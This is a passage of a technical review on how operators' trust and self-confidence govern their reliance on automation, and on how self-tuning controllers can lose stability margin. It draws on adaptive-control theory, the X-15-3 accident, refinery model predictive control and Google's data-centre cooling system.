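| Perfect display (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Very poor display (b₁ = 100) | 35% |

Without a threshold, the simulated operators switch back and forth within each trial, and with a very high threshold they never change their first choice. Neither pattern resembles what people did. The model fits almost equally well with any trust rate from 0.5 to 1, so reliance data alone are little help in estimating how fast trust changes.

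Gao and Lee's numbers for the threshold θ conflict, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse it. They calculate θ from the size of the noise and report a value of 0.27. That value follows only if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but they give 0.1 as the variance, which would make θ 0.85.

### Why the last choice matters

The gap between θ and −θ makes behaviour depend on history. The two operators in the earlier example, with trust rates of 0.5 and 0.1, both started with trust of 0.9, which fell during three faulty trials and recovered after the repair. If both have a constant self-confidence of 0.5 and a threshold θ of 0.27, then without noise they switch to manual when trust falls below 0.23 and return to automatic only when it rises above 0.77.

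The first operator's trust drops to 0.20 on the third faulty trial, and they take over by hand. The second operator's trust never goes below 0.68, so they leave the controller on throughout. Two trials after the repair, the two operators' trust is almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.72, but the first is still working the valve by hand while the second is still in automatic. Their answers to a questionnaire on trust and self-confidence would not show which operator was using which mode. The first operator goes back to automatic one trial later, when their trust reaches 0.81.

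The operator may not return to the controller at all if manual control builds their confidence. In See's experiment, participants' self-confidence rose markedly when they ran the plant by hand during automatic faults. If the first operator's self-confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.7, their trust must exceed 0.97 before they return, but it can only approach 0.9, the controller's perceived capability. They then stay in manual control even though they rate the controller as better. In the full model, random noise would eventually push their preference past the threshold for returning.

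The same gap makes operators less ready to switch off a controller that is already running. If an operator has a trust of 0.95 and a self-confidence of 0.5, trust has to fall by 0.72 before the operator switches it off. In the cooling plant, a few mild warnings can therefore reduce the operator's trust considerably with no visible effect on how the plant runs.

### The reliance curve

Averaged over many simulated operators, the switch turns into a smooth curve. Gao and Lee plotted how often their simulated operators used automatic control against the difference between trust and self-confidence, and fitted an S-shaped function to the result:

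r = 1 / (1 + exp(−5.13 (T − S + 0.09)))

When trust is 0.3 below self-confidence, reliance is 0.25. When the two are equal it is 0.61, and when trust is 0.3 above, it is 0.88. The 0.09 is the model's bias towards automatic control, which is why reliance is above 0.5 when trust and self-confidence are equal. The 5.13 sets how steeply reliance rises as trust increases relative to self-confidence. Near the middle of the curve, a rise of 0.1 in trust adds about 0.12 to reliance. When trust is already 0.3 above self-confidence, the same rise adds only about 0.05, because most of the simulated operators are already in automatic.

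The curve describes the simulation very closely (R² = 0.97), but Gao and Lee fitted it to the model's output, not to data from people. Earlier experiments by Lee and Moray support the general shape, since an S-shaped function also described the use of automation better than a straight line in those experiments. They don't support the specific values 5.13 and 0.09, which would change with the threshold, the noise and the pattern of faults in the simulation.

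The curve also leaves out history. On the second trial after the repair, it gives a reliance of about 0.83 for each of the two operators above, although one's actual reliance is 0 and the other's is 1. It reasonably describes an average over many operators or shifts, and the joint model of trust and margin uses it that way.

### Automation that is visible only while in use

An operator who has switched to manual control can return to the controller only if their trust recovers, which depends on what they can still see of its performance. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose capability is always visible from automation whose capability is visible only during use. An air traffic controller can watch how well the radar works even while not acting on its information, but people can see how well a photocopier's automatic sorter works only when they use it.

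They simulated both kinds with identical faults and a perfect display. The simulated operators behaved alike until the automation recovered. Operators who could still see the automation noticed that it had improved and went back to using it. Those who could see it only while using it were in manual control and mostly stayed there, because they couldn't see the improvement.

With the numbers from the earlier example, suppose the operator has just switched to manual, with a belief of 0.1 in the controller and a trust of 0.2, and somebody then repairs the controller. If its capability is visible, the operator goes back to it after three trials. If not, the belief drifts towards the operator's initial impression. If that impression was 0.9 and b₀ is 50, the value in Gao and Lee's simulation, the belief closes 2 per cent of the remaining gap at each step, and trust takes about 90 steps to pass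 0.77. If the initial impression was 0.7, trust never reaches 0.77, and the operator goes back only by chance.

The value of b₀ matters a lot, but the data hardly constrain it. With b₀ = 1, the operator would immediately forget the fault and return to the initial impression, so trust could recover faster in a controller the operator cannot see than in one they can. Gao and Lee found that the value of b₀ made little difference to the fit. But they treated the pasteurising plant's automatic control as always visible, because every trial began in automatic, so b₀ affected only beliefs about manual control.

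Gao and Lee suggest that visibility may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, trust did not fully recover when a faulty pump improved, but participants in two other studies returned to the automation as soon as it recovered. The explanation is plausible, though it comes from a simulation, and the experiments also differed in other ways.

Operators in the cooling plant can see how well the controller performs only while it is running, because the pressure line on the screen shows the effect of whichever of them is moving the valve. If an operator takes over after a bad night's retuning and the next night's retuning fixes the problem, the operator won't see the improvement. Likewise, an operator who leaves the plant in automatic for months gets no evidence of how well they could run it by hand. In Gao and Lee's model, their self-confidence returns to its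 initial level and stays there, however rusty they have become.

### When the difference is not enough

Williams, Yuh and Jain found that the difference between trust and self-confidence predicts reliance poorly. Their 340 participants played an online game in which they steered a penguin past six obstacles with a mouse. Before each of ten rounds, they chose whether to switch on an automated assistant, and afterwards they rated their trust in it and their self-confidence from 0 to 100. The assistant multiplied their mouse movements by a fixed factor between 0.7 and 1.5, which helped some players and hindered others. The factor changed after the fifth round.

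The researchers then fitted a model in which each player is in one of four hidden states, which combine high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. The probability of moving between states depends on the assistant's factor and on whether the player's collisions and time went up or down since the previous round. The player's probability of switching the assistant on depends on the state.

| State | Probability of using the assistant | Prediction from T − S |
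|---|---|---|
| High trust, high self-confidence | 89% | No clear preference |
| High trust, low self-confidence | 50% | Use it |
| Low trust, high self-confidence | 10% | Do not use it |
| Low trust, low self-confidence | 51% | No clear preference |

Trust determined whether confident players chose the controller or manual control, but it seemed to make no difference to the others. Williams, Yuh and Jain scored predictions of these choices on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Their model scored 0.72, and the difference between the players' own ratings scored 0.58.

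That does less damage to Lee and Moray's rule than it seems to. The new model has 152 adjustable parameters, while the rule was tested without its terms for past use and personal bias, which account for some of its success in the pasteurising plant. The labels in the table are also uncertain. The fitting procedure produces four unnamed states, and the researchers identified the high-trust ones afterwards by how often players in each state used the assistant. The probability of using it differs by only about one percentage point between the two low-confidence states, so this method can barely distinguish them. The players' own ratings show a more ordinary pattern. Reliance was high when trust was high and, among players with low trust, higher for those with low self-confidence.

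The first row conflicts most clearly with the rule, and the ratings show the same conflict. Players who were confident in both themselves and the assistant usually switched it on. In the pasteurising plant, as in the cooling plant, using the automation means giving up manual control, so trust and self-confidence compete. The game may differ because players steered the penguin whether or not the assistant was on, so a confident player had no reason to refuse help.

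The study also found that trust and self-confidence influence each other, which Gao and Lee's model does not allow. In the players' ratings, 10 extra points of self-confidence went with about 3.4 extra points of trust, and 10 extra points of trust went with about 2.4 extra points of self-confidence. If a run of good results raises both, the difference between them grows more slowly than trust alone, and reliance grows more slowly too. The effect also depends on whether players credit themselves or the assistant for the results. Williams, Yuh and Jain conclude from their model that players with low self-confidence often blamed themselves when a round went badly, and trusted the assistant more afterwards. This conclusion depends on the labels, which are uncertain.

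In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (December 2025), Jeevanandam and Jain present a model of automated driving that leaves out self-confidence. They assume that a driver uses the automation if trust is above one personal threshold, perceived risk is below another, or mental workload is above a third. Each of these quantities follows an equation like the simple trust equation, but responds to the difficulty of the road instead of the automation's performance.

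Sixteen people drove through a simulated city in a car that could steer and control its speed but might need them to take over. Construction zones made the driving difficult. The automation never made a mistake, but the participants did not know that. A model with parameters fitted to each person predicted, second by second, whether the automation was on, and it was right more than 80 per cent of the time for 13 of the 16. In the fitted models, trust crossed its threshold for nine drivers, perceived risk for five and workload for only one.

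These results make the model look slightly better than it is. It was right 100 per cent of the time for two drivers, but no threshold was crossed for either, and it is easy to predict someone who never switches. A harder test used the first half of the drive to predict the second for the seven best-fitting drivers. Accuracy was above 80 per cent for four of them, and the model correctly predicted all three takeovers by one of these drivers. For two others, accuracy was about 40 per cent, worse than random guessing.

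The model has one threshold for each quantity, whereas Gao and Lee use two with a gap between them. A driver switches off the automation when trust falls below the threshold and switches it on again as soon as trust rises above it, whatever happened before. Nobody has compared the two versions on the same data. Personal thresholds are still useful for interpreting trust ratings. Jeevanandam and Jain describe one driver with a trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, and another with a trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. The first would have to lose 0.6 of trust before taking over and the second only 0.1, so the same bad experience could make the second driver intervene but not the first.

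### Switching automation on and following its advice

Much automation is always on, and its operator can't turn it off. For example, a screener using a luggage scanner that marks suspicious bags decides only whether to agree with it each time. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, argues that people use this kind of automation differently from the kind they can switch on and off. In her reading of earlier research, trust, accuracy, task difficulty and previous experience all affect how far people depend on always-on automation. A much smaller literature on automation that people can switch on and off suggests that accuracy and difficulty matter little and that the combination of trust and self-confidence matters most.

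Her three experiments tested switchable automation. In a warehouse-management task, people used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not lower their self-confidence either, so the rule would not have predicted a change. In the second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Use again rose with trust and fell with self-confidence, and it differed between the easiest and hardest levels. The third experiment found that use depended on how hard the work felt as well as on changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence. So the rule holds for switchable automation, but workload has a separate effect that neither Lee and Moray's equation nor Gao and Lee's includes. None of the three experiments tested always-on automation, so the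 evidence for a contrast between the two kinds comes from the earlier studies.

Patton also reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and use of it, and found an average correlation of about 0.15, which would mean that trust explains about 2 per cent of the differences in use. The results ranged from −0.23, in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, to 0.71, in a study with six participants. These correlations compare different people, and the rule implies that they will be weak, because people also differ in self-confidence. An operator with a trust of 0.7 and a self-confidence of 0.9 should use the controller less than one with a trust of 0.5 and a self-confidence of 0.2. The low average is therefore a good reason not to infer use from trust alone, but it is not evidence against comparing trust with self-confidence.

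Operators can also misjudge their own ability. Patton cites work by Riley showing that people's confidence was a poor guide to their competence, and other studies in which people overrated themselves, especially on difficult tasks. An operator can therefore follow the rule exactly and still choose the worse option. Whether people start with manual control or automation may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. In one study she cites, people who did a task by hand before using the automation were more confident in themselves than those who started with the automation. In another, trust exceeded self-confidence by less among people who started with the automation.

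Unlike the participants in the pasteurising, penguin and driving experiments, the operator of the cooling plant can leave the controller on and lower its ceilings. The nearest evidence on how operators use this option comes from automation with several levels. Studies in Patton's review found that people tend to choose one level and keep it, although participants with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers, perhaps because changing took them less effort. If operators treat ceilings the same way, a ceiling raised after a quiet month may stay up long after the reasons for raising it have gone.

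## How a controller that retunes itself uses up margin

While the gain ceiling stays high, the controller can change its gain, and its tuning rule determines where the gain goes. Some rules reduce margin to improve performance, while others can reduce it with no benefit. The operator's screen looks much the same in both cases.

### The price of a higher gain

Suppose a motor turns an antenna to follow a satellite that crosses the sky at 1 degree per second. The controller measures the pointing error and commands a turning speed of *k* times that error. The motor carries out each command 0.2 seconds later. Control engineers call the motor and antenna an integrating process with a delay, because the antenna's angle is the running total of its past movement.

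The antenna has to turn at 1 degree per second to keep up with the satellite, so *k* times the error must equal 1. With *k* = 1 per second the antenna points 1 degree behind the satellite, and with *k* = 5 it points 0.2 degrees behind.

The cost of the higher gain comes from the delay. If the antenna swings back and forth, a correction that arrives half a cycle (180°) late pushes in the same direction as the swing and sustains it. The phase margin is the extra lateness, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can take before this happens. The integrating process uses up 90° of the 180°. The delay uses up more as *k* rises, because a higher gain makes the loop react to faster swings:

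phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × *k* × 0.2

| Gain *k* (per second) | Lag behind the satellite | Phase margin | Extra delay the loop can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00° | 78.5° | 1.37 s |
| 3 | 0.33° | 55.6° | 0.32 s |
| 5 | 0.20° | 32.7° | 0.11 s |
| 7 | 0.14° | 9.8° | 0.02 s |
| 7.85 | 0.13° | 0° | none |

When the gain rises from 1 to 5, the operator sees the lag fall to a fifth but doesn't see the phase margin fall from 78.5° to 32.7°. On the scale from the cooling plant, *m* falls from 1 to 0.42. The last column shows a larger drop, with the loop losing 92 per cent of its tolerance for extra delay. That column matters most if the most likely fault is a motor that becomes sluggish.

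The lost margin shows when the target jumps. With *k* = 5, the antenna overshoots a sudden 1-degree change by half a degree, while with *k* = 1 it doesn't overshoot at all. An operator who only follows satellites never runs this test. A person steering inside the loop would also use up phase margin, through their reaction delay.

### Matching a reference model

In model reference adaptive control, the best-known kind of self-tuning, the designer first describes how the process should respond. This description is a small simulation, called the reference model, that runs alongside the real process. The controller adjusts its own gains to reduce the tracking error, which is the difference between the real output and the simulated one.

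Consider a process with output *y* and a controller that sends it a command *u* to bring *y* to a target *r*. A prime marks a rate of change per second, and *y*ₘ is the output of the reference model:

- Process: y′ = −y + 2u
- Reference model: yₘ′ = −3yₘ + 3r
- Controller: u = θᵣ r − θᵧ y
- Tracking error: e = y − yₘ

The controller has two gains, θᵣ on the target and θᵧ on the measured output. With θᵣ = 1.5 and θᵧ = 1, the process behaves exactly like the reference model. An engineer who knew the process's coefficients, −1 and 2, could set the gains once and leave them. Adaptive control is meant for processes whose coefficients nobody knows, or whose coefficients change. It moves the gains as follows:

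θᵧ′ = γ e y

θᵣ′ = −γ e r

Suppose *y* and *r* are positive and the output is too high, so *e* is positive. The rule then raises θᵧ and lowers θᵣ, and both changes reduce the command. Each gain changes in proportion to the signal it multiplies, because a gain on a larger signal has more effect on the error. Engineers call this a gradient law because it moves the gains roughly in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. The direction is approximate because the rule does not account for the time a change of gain takes to affect the output. The number γ sets the speed of retuning. With γ = 1, an error of 0.1 and an output of 2, θᵧ rises by 0.2 per second.

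Aircraft use the same scheme with more signals. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) give the equations for such an autopilot in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*. Each of its gains changes in proportion to an adaptation gain, a signal and the tracking error, with weights that come from the stability proof.

### What the stability proof assumes

The proof rests on a single quantity that adds up the tracking error and the distance of the gains from their ideal values:

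V = e²/2 + [(θᵧ − 1)² + (θᵣ − 1.5)²] / γ

Under the gradient law, V changes at the rate −3e², so it can never rise. The error and the gains therefore stay bounded, and the error shrinks to zero. The ideal gains appear only in the proof, so the controller can run without them. The design requires only one fact about the process, that a larger command raises the output.

V stops falling when the error reaches zero, whatever the gains are at that moment. At a constant target, any pair of gains with θᵣ = θᵧ + 0.5 holds the output exactly on target. The ideal pair (1.5 and 1) does this, but so does 17.5 and 17. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains that gains converge to their true values if the signals vary enough, a condition called persistent excitation. Without it the gains may not converge, which the paper calls imperfect learning. A plant running well,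 with a steady output and a constant target, supplies very little of this variation.

The proof also assumes that the process has exactly the form above, with constant coefficients, noise-free measurements and an actuator that delivers every command in full. Later proofs relax some of these assumptions and add others. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) allows for actuators with limited range and speed, but assumes that the unknown quantities have known upper bounds and that every actuator keeps some of its effect.

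Guarantees may also hold only for some starting conditions. Eraslan and colleagues' autopilot keeps all its signals bounded from any starting condition if the aircraft is stable without control, but otherwise only from a restricted range of starting states and gains. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes more generally that adaptive controllers rely on approximate models that may hold only near one operating point. Once the analysis includes dynamics missing from the model, or limits on the process, the guarantees are no longer global.

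### A fast stage missing from the model

In 1985, Rohrs and colleagues published a counterexample that adaptive control textbooks still use. It uses the process above but adds a fast stage between the command and the output. The stage delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds and hardly changes their size, so a designer could reasonably leave it out of the model.

Without the fast stage, no feedback gain is too high, because the output obeys y′ = −(1 + 2θᵧ)y + 2θᵣr and a larger θᵧ only makes it settle faster. Adding the fast stage makes the loop unstable once θᵧ exceeds about 17, where it begins to oscillate 2.6 times per second. The ideal gain of 1 is far below this limit, so a fixed controller with that gain would be very safe, but the gradient law has no term that keeps θᵧ near 1.

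Rohrs and colleagues simulated standard adaptive laws on this process. The loop went unstable when the target contained a component at the critical frequency, and also when the target was constant and a small sinusoidal disturbance acted on the output. At the critical frequency the process responds half a cycle late, so the sign of the error no longer indicates which way to move the gains.

Once the oscillation starts, adaptation makes it worse. The reference model has no such oscillation, so the error and the output oscillate together, their product is positive on average, and the rule raises θᵧ further. This runaway happens inside the controller, with no operator involved.

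### Drift under noise

Ordinary sensor noise can take the gain to the same limit. Noise in the measured output also appears in the tracking error, so the product *e·y* contains the square of the noise, which is never negative. On average, every measurement pushes θᵧ up slightly. The output begins to sag below its target, and the rule for θᵣ raises that gain to bring it back. A short calculation, which treats the noise as too fast for the process to follow, shows that both gains climb together at an average rate of:

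γ × (variance of the noise) / 2

The gains θᵣ and θᵧ climb along the line θᵣ = θᵧ + 0.5, where the output stays on target. With γ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, θᵧ rises by 0.005 per second. At that rate it goes from 1 to 17 in about 53 minutes, and probably sooner, because the loop amplifies the noise as it nears the stability limit. With a target of 2, the average error stays around 0.0025 during the climb.

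In the antenna example, the higher gain at least reduced the lag. Here the controller loses its entire margin while its average performance hardly changes. The drift is steady, so a test in the first five minutes, when θᵧ has reached only 2.5, would show a healthy loop.

### Bursting

Some controllers retune by estimating the process from its data and calculating the gain from the estimate. When the data carry too little information, these controllers can suffer from bursting, in which long quiet periods alternate with short outbreaks of oscillation. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, which cites 1986 work on the subject by Anderson and colleagues, attributes bursting to a lack of persistent excitation combined with disturbances.

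In a simple case, a process's next error is *a* times the present error plus *b* times the command, where *a* and *b* are both 1. The best command is −*f* times the error, with *f* = *a*/*b* = 1, which removes the error in one step. The controller doesn't know *a* and *b*, so it estimates them and sets *f* to the ratio of the estimates. As long as *f* stays at 1, the command is always the exact opposite of the error, so the data can't separate their effects, and estimates of 0.1 and 0.1 fit as well as the true values.

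Noise can therefore move the estimates to small values without any visible effect, and once they are small, a slight further error has a large effect. If the estimate of *b* slips from 0.1 to 0.04, *f* becomes 2.5, and each error is 1.5 times the size of the last, with the opposite sign. A disturbance grows 58-fold within ten steps. These large swings provide a lot of information, so the estimates quickly return to sensible values, the oscillation stops, and the drift can begin again.

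A burst corrects itself, unlike the runaway in Rohrs's example, which could make it harder for an operator to interpret. The controller runs well for weeks, performs badly for a short time and recovers without help. An operator might blame the weather or a passing sensor fault, and would regain the trust lost during the burst in the quiet period, just as the estimates begin to drift again.

### The standard repairs and what they cost

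Engineers have several standard ways to stop the gains from drifting. The table applies each to the noisy process above, where θᵧ starts at 1, drifts up by 0.005 per second and makes the loop unstable when it reaches 17. The settings are invented.

| Repair | Change to the gradient law | Effect on the drift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | θᵧ may not exceed 5 | Drift stops at 5, after about 13 minutes | Somebody must know a safe ceiling, and the gain can't pass it even if the process needs more |
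| Dead zone | No retuning while the error is below 0.3 | Drift falls by about 97 per cent | A real error of up to 0.3 may remain indefinitely |
| Leakage | Each gain slips back towards its starting value, by 1 per cent of the difference per second | θᵧ settles at 1.5 | The slippage also undoes changes that the process needs |
| Normalisation | Divide each change by 1 + y² + r² | At a target of 2, drift is nine times slower | Retuning is slowest when the signals are largest |
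| Lower adaptation rate | Reduce γ from 1 to 0.1 | Drift is ten times slower | Correcting for a real change takes about ten times as long |

Normalisation and a lower adaptation rate only postpone the problem. At a tenth of the speed, θᵧ still reaches 17, but it takes about nine hours instead of one, which gives a person more time to notice. Leakage lets the gain settle where noise pushes it up as fast as leakage pulls it down. Leakage works well here because the starting value happens to be ideal. If the process changed and needed θᵧ = 4, leakage would keep pulling the gain back towards 1, especially in quiet periods when little else was moving it.

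Projection has the best theoretical support on this problem. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that, for a certain class of unmodeled dynamics, projection keeps all signals bounded from any starting point. It calculates the ceilings that achieve this and demonstrates them on Rohrs's counterexample. However, bounded signals may still oscillate, and calculating the ceiling requires some knowledge of the unmodeled dynamics.

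In practice, engineers may not have that knowledge. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports experiments in which projection prevented drift, but adds that there is no well-defined procedure for choosing the bound. The right bound can also change after engineers choose one. If a sticking valve lowered the stability limit from 17 to 4, a ceiling of 5 would no longer protect the loop. The cooling plant's gain ceiling is also a projection bound, but the operator sets it and can raise it after a good month.

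### Controllers that optimise a score

In model reference adaptive control without noise, the gains stop moving when the output matches the reference model. Many learning controllers have no such stopping point. In reinforcement learning, the controller varies its actions, measures a score and shifts towards the actions that scored better. An optimiser calculates the settings with the best score according to a model or past data. Neither generally has a quantity like V that can be used to prove it stable, and how much margin remains depends on what the score includes.

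If the antenna's score counted only its lag behind the satellite, every increase in gain would improve it, right up to the limit of 7.85. Now suppose that gusts also push the antenna at random and that the score is the variance of the pointing error they cause. This variance is proportional to:

(1 + sin 0.2k) / (k cos 0.2k)

The score is smallest at *k* = 3.7, where the error's standard deviation is 29 per cent lower than at *k* = 1 and the phase margin is 47.7°. A controller that optimises this score would stop there, because near the limit the loop amplifies the gusts. However, optimising the score protects the margin only while conditions stay the same. If the delay doubled to 0.4 seconds, a gain of 3.7 would leave a phase margin of about 5°. Further retuning would lower the gain to about 1.85 and restore the 47.7°, provided that nothing else went wrong first. Self-tuning can therefore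 also restore margin, which a fixed controller cannot do.

Optimisers also move operating points towards limits. To keep the cooling plant's pressure below 7 bar, the target can be at most 6.7 bar if the pressure varies by 0.3 bar, and 6.85 bar if it varies by 0.15. An optimiser scored on cooling would choose the higher target as soon as its control improved enough, which would bring the pressure closer to the relief valve's limit. The operator did the same in the original example, but only after a quiet month.

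Actuators can move only so fast, so a motor may follow small commands perfectly but fall behind on large ones, and the lag uses up phase margin as a delay does. A loop with 30° of phase margin for small movements may have none for large ones. Gaudio and colleagues point out that designers often ignore this speed limit, and they link it to crashes during the development of the Saab Gripen fighter. In their simulations, adaptive controllers that did not account for actuator limits became unstable. Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, analyse how loops with limits on actuator speed and acceleration respond to steady oscillations, and they call the combined effect of the two limits largely unexplored. Their analysis is not specific to learned controllers, but a learned controller is subject to the same actuator limits,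 and a guarantee that ignores them covers only small movements.

### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber carried it to about 14 kilometres and released it, and it could then climb to more than 100 kilometres before gliding back. Its control surfaces had almost no effect at the top of the climb and quickly regained their power on the way down, so a gain that suited thin air was much too high in dense air. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive system.

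NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked. The system raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and lowered the gain when the oscillation passed a preset size. It was designed to operate with a margin close to zero, whereas the cooling plant's controller drifts towards its limit. The MH-96 also measured how close it was to the limit, since the oscillation is a direct sign of it.

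Pilots flew the system 65 times. They rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain systems in most phases of flight and higher in thin air. In a simulator, it kept handling acceptable even with aerodynamic changes that made the aircraft unflyable without it.

According to NASA, the actual gain was often well away from the critical value, and the pilots usually couldn't tell. They also generally didn't notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the gain compensated. The system hid the changes in balance that pilots normally use to confirm that the landing gear has come down. This left them somewhat uncomfortable, although they liked the reduced workload.

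On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the one that NASA describes in detail, the pilot made a fairly modest pitch command while the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value. Large signals saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation that the system used to measure margin and that should have lowered the gain. The gain therefore stayed too high, and the loop became unstable. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the loop went into a self-sustaining oscillation. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, they had no capacity left to control roll.

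Major Michael Adams flew the fatal flight on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct it to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments, and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. Ground control told him several times that he was looking good. Meanwhile the aircraft drifted in yaw until it went into a spin near Mach 5.

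After three turns the X-15 came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later its adaptive controller, the MH-96, began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at full speed, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up. Adams died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

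Adaptation did not cause the electrical fault. Barshi and colleagues trace the fault to an experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions, because management didn't require such testing. They also blame the accident on an instrument that displayed different information in two modes, which Adams probably misread, and on ground control's failure to end the mission when the malfunctions appeared. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise describes a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures and poor interface design.

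The adaptive system did play a part after the spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that its oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to. NASA's 1971 account is slightly different: the saturated system could no longer damp the aircraft's own motions, which grew beyond what the structure could take. In both accounts the control system prevented a recovery, but neither shows that self-tuning alone was to blame. An equally high fixed gain could have produced the same oscillation with those actuators.

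The system's role before the spin is less certain. Electrical noise resembles instability to a gain changer that monitors for oscillation. NASA reports a case in which noise reduced the gains so far that the pilot switched to manual thruster control. Barshi and colleagues say that Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance, so a similar drop in gain may have contributed to the drift in yaw.

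In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its path near the top of the climb and spun, and the adaptive gains oscillated. They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller whose stability proof allows for actuators that reach the ends of their travel. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the flight. Their longer article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), develops the design further.

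The simulation by Dydek and colleagues suggests that the MH-96's way of choosing gains was a weakness that later theory can remove, but it doesn't support their claim that every X-15 flight would have been safe with the modern design. It assumes that the arcing caused an 80 per cent loss, and it replaces the pilot with a simple automatic loop that always has correct altitude and speed readings. Adams had faulty instruments and probably misread a display, and a better adaptive controller would not have corrected either problem.

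## How trust changes what the controller is allowed to do and learn

A tuning rule works within limits that people set and uses data that they help produce. As operators trust the controller more, they may widen the limits, watch the plant less, intervene less often and lose practice at running it by hand. All of these changes can affect the next retuning, although the evidence is much better for some than for others.

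### Limits that operators move

Most of the field evidence on limits comes from refineries, which use model predictive control. At each step, the controller predicts the effects of possible moves from a model of the process, then picks the most profitable ones that keep dozens of temperatures, flows and pressures within limits. These controllers don't normally retune themselves, but their operators can move the limits, much as the operator of the cooling plant can move its two ceilings.

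*Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) compares the documented limits for a refinery's distillation column with the limits that operators had set. Operators change limits temporarily to steady part of the process during a disturbance, usually by tightening them and occasionally by relaxing them. At one point in a 48-hour record, operators had lowered three upper limits by 0.3 to 3 per cent. They restored one after 12 hours, and the researchers advised the refinery's engineers to look into the other two.

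Moving a limit affects the process only if the limit is active, meaning the process is pressing against it. Only eight of this column's 58 limits were active at that point. When an active limit moves, the process follows it. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues explain in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that the optimiser in these controllers always chooses an operating point at the limits. If an operator raises an active pressure limit by 0.2 bar, the controller will use the extra 0.2 bar unless another limit stops it first.

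Human operators keep a bigger safety margin than predictive controllers do, according to Elnawawi and colleagues, partly because it is very hard for a person to hold a plant at five or ten limits at once. An engineer quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* calls this margin a "safety cushion" and says that it varies with the operator's knowledge and experience and that predictive control removes it. When operators leave more of the work to such a controller, the plant can therefore lose margin before anyone changes a limit.

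Vargan and colleagues' software estimates how much profit each tightened limit costs and lists which limits to restore. Restoring a documented limit is reasonable once a disturbance is over. But the list includes the profit lost to tighter limits without valuing what they protect, which creates the kind of pressure towards the boundary that Rasmussen described.

Operators who distrust a controller give it less authority, sometimes for poor reasons. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that operators who lose confidence may switch the controller off whenever they don't understand its actions, possibly for the rest of the shift. Or they may leave everything to the controller and blame it for every problem. In their paper machine example, a steam valve reaches its limit, and the controller lets one moisture reading drift off target to bring another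 closer. An operator used to separate control loops may mistake this sensible compromise for an overreaction.

Operators at the Mandan refinery in North Dakota had a better reason for turning off most of their predictive controller. Control Global (2007) reports that it ran for about a year before changes in the plant made its models wrong. At the oil company Saudi Aramco, which has more than 100 such controllers, Forbes and colleagues saw clearly higher use at sites where operators had basic training and talked regularly with engineers, but they give no figures.

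In these cases, operators reduced a controller's authority during disturbances or after bad experiences. The runaway in the cooling plant depends on operators also raising the limits after a long good spell, and the cases provide much less evidence about whether they do.

### From advice to direct control

In 2016, Google introduced a system that learned from sensor data and recommended cooling settings for its data centres. Operators could accept or reject its recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 the system was setting the cooling itself. Operators had said that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They had also learned useful practices from it, such as spreading the load over more equipment, so workload and trust probably both contributed to the change.

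The operators kept control of the boundaries and could return to the old rules at any time. Google started with narrow boundaries and planned to widen them as the technology matured. The system could therefore act directly, but within a smaller range than before. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40 per cent from the earlier recommendations, whereas Gamble and Gao give 12 per cent at the launch of direct control. The two figures may have different baselines, but Gamble and Gao also say that the narrow boundaries reduced the savings.

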